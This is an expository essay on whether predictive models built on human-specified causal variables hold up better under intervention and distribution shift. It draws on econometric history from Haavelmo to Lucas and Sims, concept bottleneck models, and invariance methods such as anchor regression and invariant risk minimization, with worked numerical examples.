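# Do Models Built on Human-Specified Causal Variables Hold Up Better Under Intervention and Distribution Shift?

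## What it means to make a model work through chosen variables

A predictive model estimates an outcome from other quantities. Its builders can let it use any pattern in past data that improves its predictions, whether or not the pattern reflects a cause. Or they can choose in advance variables they think cause the outcome, and make the model use them as its inputs, as an intermediate layer or as the terms of its equations. These variables are *human-specified*. Economists since the 1940s, and more recently machine learning researchers, have argued that a model built on such variables should hold up better when conditions change, even if it predicts somewhat less well while they stay the same.

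Hospital choice is a good example because researchers have modelled it both ways with the same records. In *How Do Machine Learning Algorithms Perform in Predicting Hospital Choices?*, Raval, Rosenbaum and Wilson (2021) studied parts of the United States where a natural disaster had closed a hospital, and tried to predict where later patients would go. The records include each patient's age, sex, zip code and diagnosis. The simplest method groups past patients by zip code, severity of illness, age and type of diagnosis, then calculates the share of each group that went to each hospital. Those shares are the predicted probabilities for a new patient in the same group. Decision-tree models also group patients, but an algorithm chooses the groups. Neither method models why a patient prefers one hospital to another.

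The economic model starts from such an account. It assumes that patients care about how long the journey takes and how good the hospital is, and it writes the value of hospital h to patient i as

u(i,h) = δ(i,h) + ε(i,h)

Here δ is the part that observed quantities explain, and ε covers everything else. δ combines a function of travel time with a term for the hospital's quality, which may differ between, say, heart patients and women giving birth. The patient goes to the hospital with the highest u. Under the usual assumption about how ε varies, the probability of choosing h is exp δ(i,h) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the hospitals open to that patient. Past data determine the numbers, such as how strongly an extra ten minutes of travel deters an elderly patient, but the researchers decided beforehand that distance matters through travel time.

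When a hospital closes, both kinds of model remove it and scale up the shares of the rest in proportion. If a group's shares were 50, 30 and 20 percent and the first hospital shuts, the other two get 60 and 40. The models differ in how they estimate the original shares. In a zip code where almost everyone used the closed hospital, the grouping model has only a handful of past patients from which to predict where the others might go, while the economic model can use data on how patients across the whole area responded to travel time. The best machine learning models in this study still predicted 46 percent of post-disaster choices correctly, against 40 percent for the economic model, even though the wider data should in principle help the economic model.

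### Mechanisms, interventions and shifts

The travel-time model is a *structural model*, meaning that its equations are meant to describe the mechanism that produces the data, here patients' preferences and the options open to them. The table of shares by zip code and diagnosis is a *reduced-form model*, which describes how outcomes vary with observed variables without representing the mechanism behind the relation. Low and Meghir (2017), in *The Use of Structural Models in Econometrics*, say the main reason to build a structural model is to analyse policies that differ from the one in force.

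"Structural" and "reduced form" once had narrower meanings. The econometricians of the Cowles Commission, who developed the first rigorous framework for policy analysis, called a relation structural if it stayed the same under a stated class of policy interventions (Heckman, 2010, *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*). A reduced form was derived from a structural model. In the textbook case, a supply equation and a demand equation each link price to quantity, and solving them together gives the reduced form, which expresses price and quantity as functions of outside factors alone (Haile, 2021, *Structural vs. Reduced Form*). Haile regards most current uses of "reduced form" as wrong or incoherent. His complaint is fair, but the looser sense is more useful for comparing economic models with machine learning, since most machine learning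 models have no structural model from which they could be derived.

The older definition of "structural" also includes the idea of *invariance*. A relation is invariant if it stays the same across a stated set of environments or interventions. The set must be stated because a relation may hold under one change but not another. A model therefore need not be structural in every part. Heckman credits the economist Jacob Marschak with observing in 1953 that many policy questions require only certain combinations of a model's parameters, namely those that the policy does not change.

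An *intervention* is an action that sets a variable or changes a rule in the world, rather than just observing the variable's value. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues give the example that open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop it. They treat each variable as the output of a function of its direct causes and some noise. A "hard" intervention replaces that function with a constant, as when someone fixes a thermostat at 20 degrees. A "soft" intervention changes the function or the noise, as when free taxi rides to hospital change how much distance matters to patients. An intervention need not be a human action. In the interventionist theories described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, it is a causal process that comes from outside the system in the appropriate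 way, so an earthquake that shuts a hospital can qualify.

Conditions can also differ without any deliberate act. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it later has to deal with. If X stands for the inputs and Y for the outcome, their joint distribution splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

In a *covariate shift* only the first factor changes. Weather stations in Switzerland and Austria stand at different altitudes, but Schölkopf and colleagues point out that the relation of temperature to altitude should be much the same in both countries. In a *mechanism shift* the second factor changes. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of American states, which apply different eligibility rules for food stamps, so two identical households in different states may not both receive them.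 Much of the literature calls this "concept shift", which is confusing in this field because "concept" also means a named variable inside a model.

The two shifts are harder to tell apart in practice than on paper. Reddy and colleagues note that a hidden factor which influences both inputs and outcome will, when it changes, usually move both terms at once. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, identify a further difficulty. If some inputs occur only in the new conditions, the old data contain nothing about the outcome at those inputs, and the usual measure of mechanism shift has no definite value. (Their remedy is to compare each new case with nearby old ones.)

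Whether a change in the world counts as a mechanism shift also depends on which inputs the model uses. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts skin cancer from causes of the disease and from symptoms. One of the symptoms looks different in two populations with different skin tones, so P(Y | X) changes between them for a model that relies on that symptom. It stays the same for a model that uses only the causes, provided that the causes produce the disease in the same way in both groups. This is the main argument for causal inputs. But a second symptom might look alike in both populations, and a model that ignored it would lose useful information for no benefit. Causal inputs also wouldn't help in the food stamps example, where the rule that connects causes to outcome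 differs.

### Three ways to impose the variables

In the mildest form of constraint, the researcher chooses which columns of a table the model may see, then trains an ordinary learning algorithm on them. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, did this for a range of prediction tasks, including whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes. They counted a variable as a *causal feature* only if it almost certainly influenced the outcome and it was hard to argue that the outcome influenced it. For diabetes, education and past smoking qualified. They put obesity in a wider "arguably causal" set because insulin therapy can lead to weight gain. They classed high blood pressure as an *anti-causal feature*, one that the outcome influences, because diabetes raises the risk of it.

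This approach makes little sense for images, because no single pixel causes anything of interest. A model can instead take in the raw image and pass its prediction through a layer of named variables, called a *concept bottleneck*. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, used one to grade arthritis from knee X-rays. One network, g, estimates ten clinical features of the X-ray x, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space. A second network, f, receives only those ten estimates and produces the grade, so the prediction is f(g(x)). People must label the ten features on the training X-rays, but not on new ones. If f also received the image, the model would have a *bypass*, a path by which information reaches the prediction without going through the named variables, and those variables would no longer constrain the prediction very much.

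A bottleneck does not by itself make a model causal. Radiologists use the same ten features to assign the arthritis grade, so the features are closer to criteria for the grade than to causes of the disease. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) object in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* that the standard design treats every named variable as if it acted directly on the outcome. A model that diagnoses lung cancer from both "smoker" and "cough" might suggest that cough medicine lowers the risk of cancer.

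The strictest option is to fix the equations that link the variables, or at least their form. The hospital model, for example, adds a quality term to a function of travel time and estimates only the coefficients from data. Physical models, which usually consist of differential equations, are the most constrained. De Felice and colleagues combine fixed structure with a bottleneck. They arrange the named variables in a causal graph and compute each as a weighted sum of its direct causes, but a neural network sets new weights for each input. An automated procedure can propose the graph in place of an expert.

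These constraints fail in different ways, so a poor result for one is weak evidence against another. Restricting the inputs to causes discards useful clues, such as high blood pressure, which helps predict diabetes but does not cause it. A bottleneck model takes in the whole image but loses any information outside the named features, and g can misjudge the named features themselves. Fixed equations may use the right variables in the wrong form. If patients mind a journey mainly when it involves a toll bridge, a smooth function of travel time will miss that however much data is available.

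### Two senses of "intervention"

Researchers who work on concept bottlenecks use "intervention" to mean correcting the model's estimate of a named variable, which is different from changing the world, as closing a hospital does. A user sees that the estimate is wrong and overwrites it with the true value, and f then recomputes the prediction. *Concept correction* is a clearer term. Experiments usually simulate the user. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), for instance, replaces the model's estimates with the correct annotations, one group of concepts after another, and tracks how accuracy rises.

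Koh and colleagues say explicitly that they study changes to a value inside the model, not changes to the thing it represents. Their example is swelling in an arthritic knee. Swelling accompanies arthritis, so a model that has missed it will probably grade the knee more accurately once a doctor corrects the estimate. But inducing swelling in a healthy knee would not make it arthritic. A model may therefore respond very well to concept correction and still give entirely wrong answers about the effect of a treatment. Correction also adds information from a person who knows the true value, so some of the improvement comes from that person, not from any robustness in the model.

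### Cost, gain and the shift gap

We compare a constrained model with an unconstrained one by measuring the accuracy of each in two settings. *In-domain accuracy* is accuracy on new cases from the training conditions, and *out-of-domain accuracy* is accuracy on cases from other conditions. The *in-domain drop* is the unconstrained model's in-domain accuracy minus the constrained model's. The *robustness gain* is the constrained model's out-of-domain accuracy minus the unconstrained model's, and it may be negative.

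Many studies also report a *shift gap*, which Nastl and Hardt define as out-of-domain accuracy minus in-domain accuracy. It is usually negative, and a value nearer zero means a smaller loss. It seems a natural measure of robustness, but it can mislead badly, as some invented accuracies show (all figures are in percentage points):

| Model | In-domain | Out-of-domain | Shift gap | Predictive cost | Robustness gain |
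|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 90 | 82 | −8 | – | – |
| Constrained model A | 86 | 85 | −1 | 4 | 3 |
| Constrained model B | 78 | 76 | −2 | 12 | −6 |

Both constrained models have a much smaller shift gap than the unconstrained one. Model A has earned it, since it is more accurate once conditions change. Model B is worse everywhere, and its accuracy falls less only because it had less to lose. The arithmetic behind this is simple:

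improvement in shift gap = robustness gain + predictive cost

For model B that is −6 + 12 = 6. A constraint that lowers in-domain accuracy but leaves out-of-domain accuracy unchanged therefore shrinks the shift gap by the amount of the in-domain loss.

Nastl and Hardt's data include a case close to model B. In the task of predicting deaths in hospital, the causal features had a better shift gap than the full set of features, but only because the model that used them predicted the more common outcome for essentially everyone. Such a model's accuracy equals the share of patients with that outcome, so it barely changes if the share is similar in the new hospital population.

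Even for model A, the constraint improves average performance only if more than four in seven future cases come from the changed conditions. If p is the fraction of cases from those conditions, the gain there, p × 3, must exceed the loss in the remaining cases, (1 − p) × 4.

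## The economists' argument that fitted relations break when policy changes

In 1938 the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch criticised a statistical model of the economy that Jan Tinbergen had built for the League of Nations. As Sergi recounts in *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, Frisch objected that the coefficients in Tinbergen's equations would change if policy changed, which he called a lack of "autonomy". Trygve Haavelmo, a founder of the Cowles approach to econometrics, developed this objection into a general argument in 1944.

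### Autonomy

Haavelmo gave the example of a driver who tests a car on a flat, dry road and establishes an accurate relation between the pressure on the accelerator and the car's top speed. That relation is good enough for driving at a chosen speed, but a change in the condition of any working part may make it inaccurate. The laws of friction and thermodynamics are much more autonomous, because each still describes its part of the mechanism even when other parts change.

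His definition starts from all the structures that the economy might plausibly have. The larger the set of structures in which a relation holds, the more autonomous it is. So autonomy is a form of invariance that comes in degrees. (Statisticians now prove worst-case guarantees over sets of interventions that they specify in a similar way.)

A relation can fit the data exactly and still have very little autonomy. Haavelmo showed this with a model of banks. When banks set a low interest rate, firms borrow more than households save, and the extra credit pushes prices up. Call the excess of borrowing over saving E. Prices rise at the rate k × E, where k is a positive number, and a higher interest rate reduces E. Now suppose that for some years the banks protect their reserves by raising the interest rate whenever E is positive, at the rate c × E. Dividing one expression by the other gives

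rate at which prices rise = (k/c) × rate at which the interest rate rises

Data from those years would show prices rising fastest when interest rates rose fastest. A forecaster could rely on that pattern as long as the banks kept behaving the same way. But anyone who interpreted it as the effect of raising interest rates would get the sign wrong, because in this economy a higher rate slows inflation.

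The data alone cannot show which relations are autonomous, because one can derive endless others from any system of equations that fit equally well. Haavelmo thought that picking out the autonomous ones took knowledge of the subject and some intuition, which is an early argument for human-specified variables. His second argument was that a factor may have a large potential influence on the outcome and yet contribute nothing to the variation in a particular dataset. If a tax rate has not changed for twenty years, a procedure that selects variables by their predictive value will drop it, even though it may matter a great deal once it changes. Haavelmo thought economists often discarded part of a theory because a simpler relation fit the data, and were then surprised by a "break in structure" that the discarded part could have explained.

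A long record of good forecasts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a relation with little autonomy will last until something it depends on changes, which may take decades.

### When a forecast needs structure

In 1953 Jacob Marschak, another Cowles economist, examined which forecasts need structural relations. He defined a structure as the relations that describe human behaviour, institutions and technology, and the probability distribution of the random disturbances in those relations. Rust (2014), in *The Limits of Inference with Theory*, points out that this definition does not require people to be rational, so a model of people who cling to old habits can also be structural.

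How much structure a forecaster needs depends on the question. Heckman, building on Marschak, separates evaluating a policy that has already run from the two harder tasks of predicting its effects somewhere else and predicting the effects of a policy that nobody has tried. If a job-training programme has run in Chicago, a good comparison of participants with similar non-participants may be enough to measure its effect there. Predicting its effect in rural Texas requires an assumption about what the two places have in common. An untried programme has no participants to compare, so the forecaster has to predict its effect from relations that existed before it. Todd and Wolpin (2023) likewise treat invariance as critical for judging untried programmes or untried changes to existing ones. Heckman writes in *Econometric Causality* (2023) that the only way to avoid relying on invariance is to run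 a demonstration programme, which means the policy is no longer untried.

### Lucas's version

Robert Lucas made the best-known statement of the argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), although he thought that Marschak, Tinbergen and others had anticipated most of it. He was writing about the large macroeconomic models of the time, which economists used to forecast the next few quarters and to simulate policies that no government had yet adopted. The simulations implied that a country could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation. Lucas considered the models good at forecasting but useless for these simulations.

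The argument has four premises:

1. The equations of such a model describe decisions, such as how much households spend and how much firms invest.
2. People who decide well look ahead, so their decisions depend on how they expect incomes, taxes and prices to behave.
3. A change in policy changes how those quantities behave.
4. People understand the change and adjust their expectations.

The coefficients therefore change when policy does, and a simulation that keeps the old ones will be wrong. Lucas's one-sentence summary includes only the first two premises and the conclusion, which does not follow without the other premises. The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Lucas accepted that if a government changes course through a series of unannounced decisions, people will learn about it slowly and nobody will be able to predict their response with any model, including his. He thought forecasts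 were possible only when the new policy was a rule that the public knew and understood.

He also had an explanation for why the existing models forecast so well. Forecasters paid little attention to data from before 1947 and re-estimated their equations often. When an equation's recent errors all ran in one direction, they shifted its constant term to compensate. A model that people keep correcting this way can follow slow changes in behaviour for a few quarters even if none of its coefficients is stable. So its in-domain accuracy is no evidence that it would stay accurate under an intervention.

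Lucas calculated how large the error could be for one policy, a tax credit that refunds part of the cost of new equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such credits on the assumption that firms believed them to be permanent. But governments use them to fight recessions, and a firm that expects the credit to disappear next year has a strong reason to buy now. Let p be the chance that a credit now in force continues next year, and q the chance that the government introduces one next year if there is none now. With a cost of capital r and a depreciation rate δ, the effect on investment of switching the credit on is proportional to

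1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)

For an unexpected credit that firms believe is permanent, p is 1 and q is 0, so the expression reduces to r + δ. Lucas set r at 14 percent and δ at 15 percent, which gives 0.29. If the credit always lasts one year and then stays off for five years on average, p is 0 and q is 0.2, and the expression is 1.31, about 4.5 times the value for a permanent credit. In the extreme case where the credit is on every other year, the ratio is about 7. Lucas derived these ratios from assumed behaviour and did not measure how firms responded. He noted that they would probably be somewhat smaller if firms took more than a year to adjust.

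### A worked example

Lucas's third case was the Phillips curve, the relation between inflation and unemployment or output. In his version, the fitted coefficients depend on how persistent inflation is, so a policy that changes the persistence also changes the coefficients.

Suppose workers ask for a pay rise equal to b times the inflation they expect next year, and b is 1. Inflation is persistent, so next year's rate is on average 0.9 times this year's, and workers know this. When inflation is 5 percent, they expect 4.5 percent and ask for a 4.5 percent rise, so requested pay rises in the data equal 0.9 times current inflation.

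A reduced-form model consists of that single number, 0.9. A structural model splits it in two:

wage demand = b × ρ × current inflation

Here ρ is the persistence of inflation, which the modeller can estimate from past inflation alone, and b describes the workers. Both models fit the old data equally well, so the modeller loses no predictive accuracy by using the structural one.

The central bank then adopts a policy that cuts persistence to 0.2. At 5 percent inflation the reduced-form model still predicts wage demands of 4.5 percent, while the structural model predicts 1 × 0.2 × 5, or 1.0 percent. If people are fully forward-looking, 1.0 is right and the reduced-form model is 3.5 points too high. The policy has caused a mechanism shift in the relation of wages to current inflation but has not changed the relation of wages to expected inflation.

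Now suppose that half of expectations still follow the old rule. True wage demands are then halfway between 4.5 and 1.0, at 2.75 percent, and both models miss by 1.75 points in opposite directions. The result for other shares is as follows (wage demands in percent, errors in percentage points):

| Expectations that still follow the old rule | True wage demand | Reduced-form error | Structural error |
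|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | +3.5 | 0 |
| 20% | 1.7 | +2.8 | −0.7 |
| 50% | 2.75 | +1.75 | −1.75 |
| 80% | 3.8 | +0.7 | −2.8 |

The structural model does better only if fewer than half of expectations follow the old rule. A modeller could add that share to the equations, since a structural model does not have to treat everyone as rational. But the modeller could not estimate the share from any wage and inflation data collected before the change, because under the old policy the rule and the well-informed forecast were both 0.9 times current inflation.

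Lucas's argument shows that fitted relations can fail when policy changes, but it doesn't show that any given structural model will succeed. Economists have often treated the second claim as if it followed from the first. Sergi traces this to the 1980s, when one school held that a model's parameters must be stable if its equations describe individuals who plan ahead and make the best choices open to them. Keynesian economists replied that stability was a matter of evidence, and tested whether coefficients had moved. The disagreement persists among users of dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which have equations of this kind and are now run by many central banks. In 2012 a report on the Bank of Israel's model described it as immune to Lucas's critique because it had such equations. The same year Charles Plosser, a prominent member of the first school, complained that the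 critique applied to current DSGE models.

Lucas himself took different positions. Sergi notes that the 1976 paper contains no econometric tests, though Lucas maintained in a letter that its three cases counted as empirical evidence. In 1979 he and Thomas Sargent wrote that whether a model is structural is "an empirical, not a theoretical" question. That seems right, and it applies to their own models as much as to the ones they criticised.

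### Sims and the "incredible" assumptions

To estimate a structural model, an economist has to make assumptions that the data cannot confirm. For example, data on wheat prices and quantities do not by themselves separate demand from supply, because each observed price reflects both. This is the *identification problem*. The economist might assume that rainfall affects how much wheat farmers grow but not how much wheat people want at a given price. Price changes due to rainfall then trace out the demand curve. The large macroeconomic models needed many such assumptions.

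Christopher Sims objected in 1980 that these assumptions were "incredible", as Heckman (1999) reports in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*. Sims accepted the idea of structure, and adopted the Cowles economists' definition of it in a passage that Rust quotes, but he doubted whether economists had found any.

The wage example contains an assumption of this sort, namely that current inflation affects wage demands only through expected inflation. Suppose instead that some contracts tie pay directly to current inflation, and that this accounts for 0.3 of the observed 0.9. The remaining 0.6 comes from expectations, so b is two-thirds. This account fits the old data as well as the structural model does, but the correct prediction after the policy change is now 5 × (0.3 + ⅔ × 0.2), or about 2.2 percent, more than twice what the structural model predicts.

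Sims and others turned to *vector autoregressions*, which predict each variable from the recent past of all of them and impose much less theory. Heckman judged that these described macroeconomic data more accurately than the Cowles models had, but critics found them hard to interpret and of little use for evaluating policy. A vector autoregression with no further structure is a reduced-form model, so the Lucas critique applies in full when anyone uses it to simulate a new policy rule, and the fitted relations may break. Sims's objection means that economists who impose more theory to avoid this risk may be relying on false assumptions.

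### Marschak's maxim

Marschak observed that many policy questions can be answered with only some of a model's parameters, or with combinations of them, which partly solves this problem. Heckman named the observation *Marschak's maxim* and describes it as Occam's razor applied to policy. The economist first asks what a particular policy would leave unchanged, then estimates only the quantities needed to predict its effect. Combinations of parameters are often much easier to estimate than the separate parameters, and they require weaker assumptions.

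In the wage example, suppose a new policy reduces the size of price shocks but leaves the persistence of inflation at 0.9. The product b × ρ doesn't change, so the reduced-form coefficient still gives the right answer, even if nobody knows b or how many people follow old habits. If the policy changes persistence, the coefficient alone no longer gives the right answer.

A study of college attendance by Stephen Cameron and Christopher Taber, which Heckman cites, shows how a simple assumption about choice can extend what past data can predict. A student enrols if the expected gain in earnings exceeds the cost, so only the difference between them matters. A $1,000 fall in tuition should then have the same effect on enrolment as a $1,000 rise in the expected gain. Past changes in tuition can therefore be used to predict the response to a change in the returns to college, even if those returns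 have never varied. But the prediction depends on students treating the two sums as equivalent, and a student who can't borrow may care much more about tuition now than about earnings in ten years.

Applying the maxim also requires judging correctly what the policy won't change. A small tuition subsidy probably won't affect graduates' earnings, but one large enough to send many more people to college might lower them. A forecast that held earnings fixed would then be wrong.

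### Experiments or models

Economists outside macroeconomics have had much the same argument about job training, schooling and taxes. The dispute goes back at least to 1947, when Tjalling Koopmans, also of the Cowles Commission, criticised a large statistical study of business cycles for refusing to use any theory of behaviour. By the 1980s critics were instead attacking structural estimates, which do rely on theory. Reviews had found that some of these estimates were absurd and that many changed a great deal when the researcher changed an assumption. In 1986 Robert LaLonde compared standard structural methods with a randomised experiment on job training, and many economists concluded that the methods could not reproduce the experiment's results. Heckman disputes that conclusion. In 1989 he and Joseph Hotz tested the competing models on data from before the programme, and he reports that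 the models that passed came close to the experimental estimates.

Many economists nevertheless gave up on structural models and looked for better comparisons. This *design-based* work relies on experiments, or on events that resemble them, such as a lottery for school places. If chance decides who gets a place, the later difference between winners and losers measures the effect of winning, and the researcher needs no model of how pupils learn. Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke argued in 2010 that such methods had caused a "credibility revolution". In the passages that Rust quotes, they complain of a "distressing lack of robustness to changes in key assumptions" in earlier work and credit better research designs for the improvement since then. The methods are also simpler, so other researchers can repeat the analysis and check how much the result depends on each choice.

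Structural economists reply that design-based studies also make assumptions, but often leave them unstated. Michael Keane has argued this at length. Heckman gives the example of a randomised trial that cautious people refuse to join, so its results describe only those willing to take the risk. Structural economists also argue that an experiment measures only the effect of the policy that the researchers tried. To predict the effect of a subsidy twice as large, or one with different conditions, someone has to assume how people would respond. Kenneth Wolpin made this case in his 2013 book, *The Limits of Inference without Theory*.

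Rust, who also builds structural models, reviewed the book and agreed with most of it, but he thought Wolpin had passed over serious limits of those models. There may be no parameters that are invariant to policy. The calculations grow so fast with the number of variables that economists can work out the implications of only fairly simple theories. Competing theories can fit the same data, so the choice between them rests on convenient assumptions about functional form. Many economic theories also allow several outcomes in the same circumstances without determining which will occur.

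The two sides are partly answering different questions. A good experiment is more trustworthy than a model that needs many assumptions to reach the same estimate, provided the policy has already run in similar conditions. Predicting the effects of an untried policy requires some assumption about what stays the same, and a structural model at least makes that assumption explicit so that others can criticise it. It is less clear whether this has made policy forecasts more accurate. Nearly four decades after Lucas's paper, Rust considered the question unsettled, because there were few clear cases in which a structural model had measurably improved actual policy.

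## What statistical theory guarantees, and at what price

Statisticians have proved part of the economists' argument. Under certain conditions, a model that predicts an outcome from its direct causes alone has the lowest worst-case error of any model across interventions of any strength on the inputs. But it usually predicts less accurately than an unconstrained model when nothing changes.

Let X be the inputs, Y the outcome and S the set of inputs that directly cause Y. Let 𝒫 be the set of distributions that the model may meet after training. The problem is to find the prediction function f that minimises

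max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[(Y − f(X))²]

where E_P is the average under distribution P. If 𝒫 contains the results of all possible interventions on the inputs, the solution is the *causal predictor*

f(x) = E[Y | X_S = x_S]

which is the average outcome among cases with the same values of the direct causes. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, discuss the linear version, where the solution is the list of causal coefficients, and trace it back to the invariance that Haavelmo described in 1944.

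In the proof, Y is a function of its direct causes plus independent noise. The causal predictor's error is just the noise, so its mean squared error is the same after every intervention on the inputs. One such intervention replaces all the inputs outside S with random numbers. Those inputs then carry no information about Y, so no predictor can have a lower error than the causal one. Every other predictor's worst-case error is therefore at least as large as the causal predictor's.

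The result depends on four conditions:

1. The data include every direct cause of Y. A missing cause does little harm if it is unrelated to the inputs, because it just adds to the noise. If it also influences an input, a regression on X_S no longer recovers the causal relation.
2. The mechanism that produces Y stays the same. Nobody intervenes on Y itself, and the noise keeps its distribution.
3. Some of the possible interventions are strong. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, prove that a single intervention is enough if it removes all dependence between the inputs and the noise. In a linear model, shifts of unlimited size in every direction also suffice.
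4. The causal relation is known wherever an intervention may push the inputs. If training data cover only doses up to 10 milligrams, a flexible curve can take any shape at 20, and only an assumption about its form can settle the matter.

Even then, the error stays constant only if the size of the noise doesn't depend on the causes. Otherwise the relation is still invariant, but cases may move to a region where the outcome is harder to predict.

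### A break-even example

Suppose that X1, e and u are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that

Y = X1 + e

X2 = Y + u

X1 is a cause of Y, and X2 is an effect of Y, like a symptom of a disease. A model that uses only X1 has error e and a mean squared error of 1. A model that uses both inputs can do better, because X2 − X1 equals e + u, and half of that is the best available estimate of e. Adding this estimate to X1 gives a prediction equal to the average of X1 and X2, with error (e − u)/2 and a mean squared error of 0.5. Using only the cause therefore doubles the mean squared error while conditions stay the same.

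Now something shifts X2 by an amount d without affecting Y, as when a new laboratory's readings are all too high. The prediction from both inputs moves by d/2, and the mean squared error becomes

0.5 + d²/4

The causal predictor still has an error of 1, so it does better only if d exceeds √2, or about 1.41. The standard deviation of X2 in training is about 1.73, so the shift must exceed about 0.8 standard deviations for the constraint to reduce error. A shift that large would often be visible in the inputs before anyone had seen the new outcomes.

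The type of intervention matters as well as its size. If someone fixes X2 at 0, its usual average, X2 no longer helps predict Y, and the model that averages the two inputs has an error of 1.25. The causal predictor has a lower error, even though 0 is not an unusual value for X2. The theorem needs only one intervention that cuts a link in this way.

*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) examines average rather than worst-case performance in a similar model, where the strength of the link from Y to its effect varies at random between settings. If the strength averages zero, so that the link is as likely to be negative as positive, the causal predictor does at least as well on average as a model that pools all the data. If the link usually has the same sign, the causal predictor is guaranteed to do better only when the strength varies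 enough.

### Protection against limited shifts

Few real shifts are unlimited, and a model does not have to choose between ignoring X2 and trusting it fully. If it gives X2 a weight of w and X1 a weight of 1 − w, its mean squared error is

(1 − w)² + w² + w²d²

When shifts can be at most D, the weight with the lowest worst-case error is 1/(2 + D²). For D = 1.41 that is a quarter. The mean squared errors are as follows:

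| Shift in X2 | X1 alone | Equal weights | Weight of ¼ on X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 2.75 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 6.75 | 2.19 |

The compromise outperforms the causal predictor for every shift up to about 2.45 and loses only 0.13 when there is no shift. For any finite limit D, the best weight on X2 is above zero, so the causal predictor is the best choice only when shifts of this kind are unbounded.

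*Anchor regression*, the method that Rothenhäusler and colleagues propose, finds such compromises from data. It requires a recorded variable A, the anchor, which comes from outside the system and shifted it during training. A might be the laboratory batch, the location or the year. The method splits each prediction error into the part that a linear function of A can predict and the remainder, and chooses the coefficients that minimise

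mean square of the remainder + γ × mean square of the part that A predicts

With γ = 1, this is ordinary least squares. As γ grows, the solution approaches the instrumental-variables estimate, which equals the causal coefficients if A affects Y only through the inputs and is unrelated to any hidden causes. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the sum equals the worst mean squared error over all shifts in the directions A moved the data, up to √γ times their typical size in training. In the example, if A had shifted X2 by 1 or −1 during training, γ = 2 would give exactly the weight of a quarter.

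The guarantee holds even if A affects Y directly, although this method can't recover the causal coefficients in that case. But it does not cover shifts in directions in which A never moved anything. The user also has to choose γ, which amounts to guessing how large future shifts will be. Christiansen and colleagues prove that a predictor tuned to one set of interventions can do worse than the causal one if the real interventions fall outside that set. The table shows this at a shift of 3. The causal predictor is therefore a safer choice for people who can't estimate the size of future shifts.

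### Looking for invariance in data

Everything so far assumes someone knows which inputs are causes. Data from several environments, such as different hospitals or years, can sometimes reveal them. Suppose the variances of X1 and u are both 1 in one environment and both 3 in another, while the variance of e is 1 in both. The best weight on X2 is then 1/2 in the first environment and 1/4 in the second, but a regression on X1 alone has a coefficient of 1 and the same error distribution in both.

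*Invariant causal prediction*, which Jonas Peters and colleagues published in 2016, uses this pattern. It fits a regression on every subset of the inputs, keeps the subsets whose errors have the same distribution in all environments, and returns only the inputs that all the kept subsets share. This method is cautious about identifying causes, but it predicts poorly. If the environments are identical, every subset passes, including the empty one, so the method returns no inputs. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues instead use whichever passing subset predicts best. Searching every subset soon becomes impractical for both methods, since 20 inputs have more than a million subsets.

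A relation that is stable across the training environments may still fail in a new one. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues assume that it won't, and say that training data cannot test this assumption. They doubt that anyone can prove a useful guarantee about an unseen environment without a similar assumption.

The best invariant set often includes more than the causes. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, analyse the "stable blanket", which contains the causes of Y, some of Y's direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. It leaves out any effect that someone may intervene on and everything downstream of such an effect. In the skin cancer example, it would keep the symptom that looks the same in both populations. They prove that a predictor based on this set is at least as accurate as one based on the causes alone in every environment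 the interventions can produce. So a modeller who knows which variables might be disturbed has no reason to discard all the effects of Y.

Even the stable blanket can leave out a useful predictor. In one of their counterexamples, Y is a coin flip that affects both X1 and X2. X1 equals Y, except that when X2 is 1, X1 differs from Y with probability p. Interventions can change how X2 is generated, and X1 depends on X2, so the stable blanket contains neither. The resulting model always predicts a probability of one half and has a mean squared error of 0.25. But if p is 0.1, X1 matches Y at least 90% of the time whatever happens to X2, and a model that uses X1 never has an error above 0.09.

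These methods need a table of meaningful variables, and a photograph has only pixels. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed a method for such data. They imagine a classifier that recognises cows by the green pasture behind them and fails on a photograph of a cow on a beach. Their method trains a network to turn the image into features for which a single final layer is optimal in every training environment at once. Pasture should drop out, because its relation to cows varies between countries. The exact problem is hard to compute, so the practical version minimises

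the sum over environments of [ R(Φ) + λ × (slope of R(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ is the network's prediction and R is its error in that environment. The slope is zero when scaling all the predictions up or down would not reduce that error, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. If the method worked reliably, people would not have to specify the causal variables.

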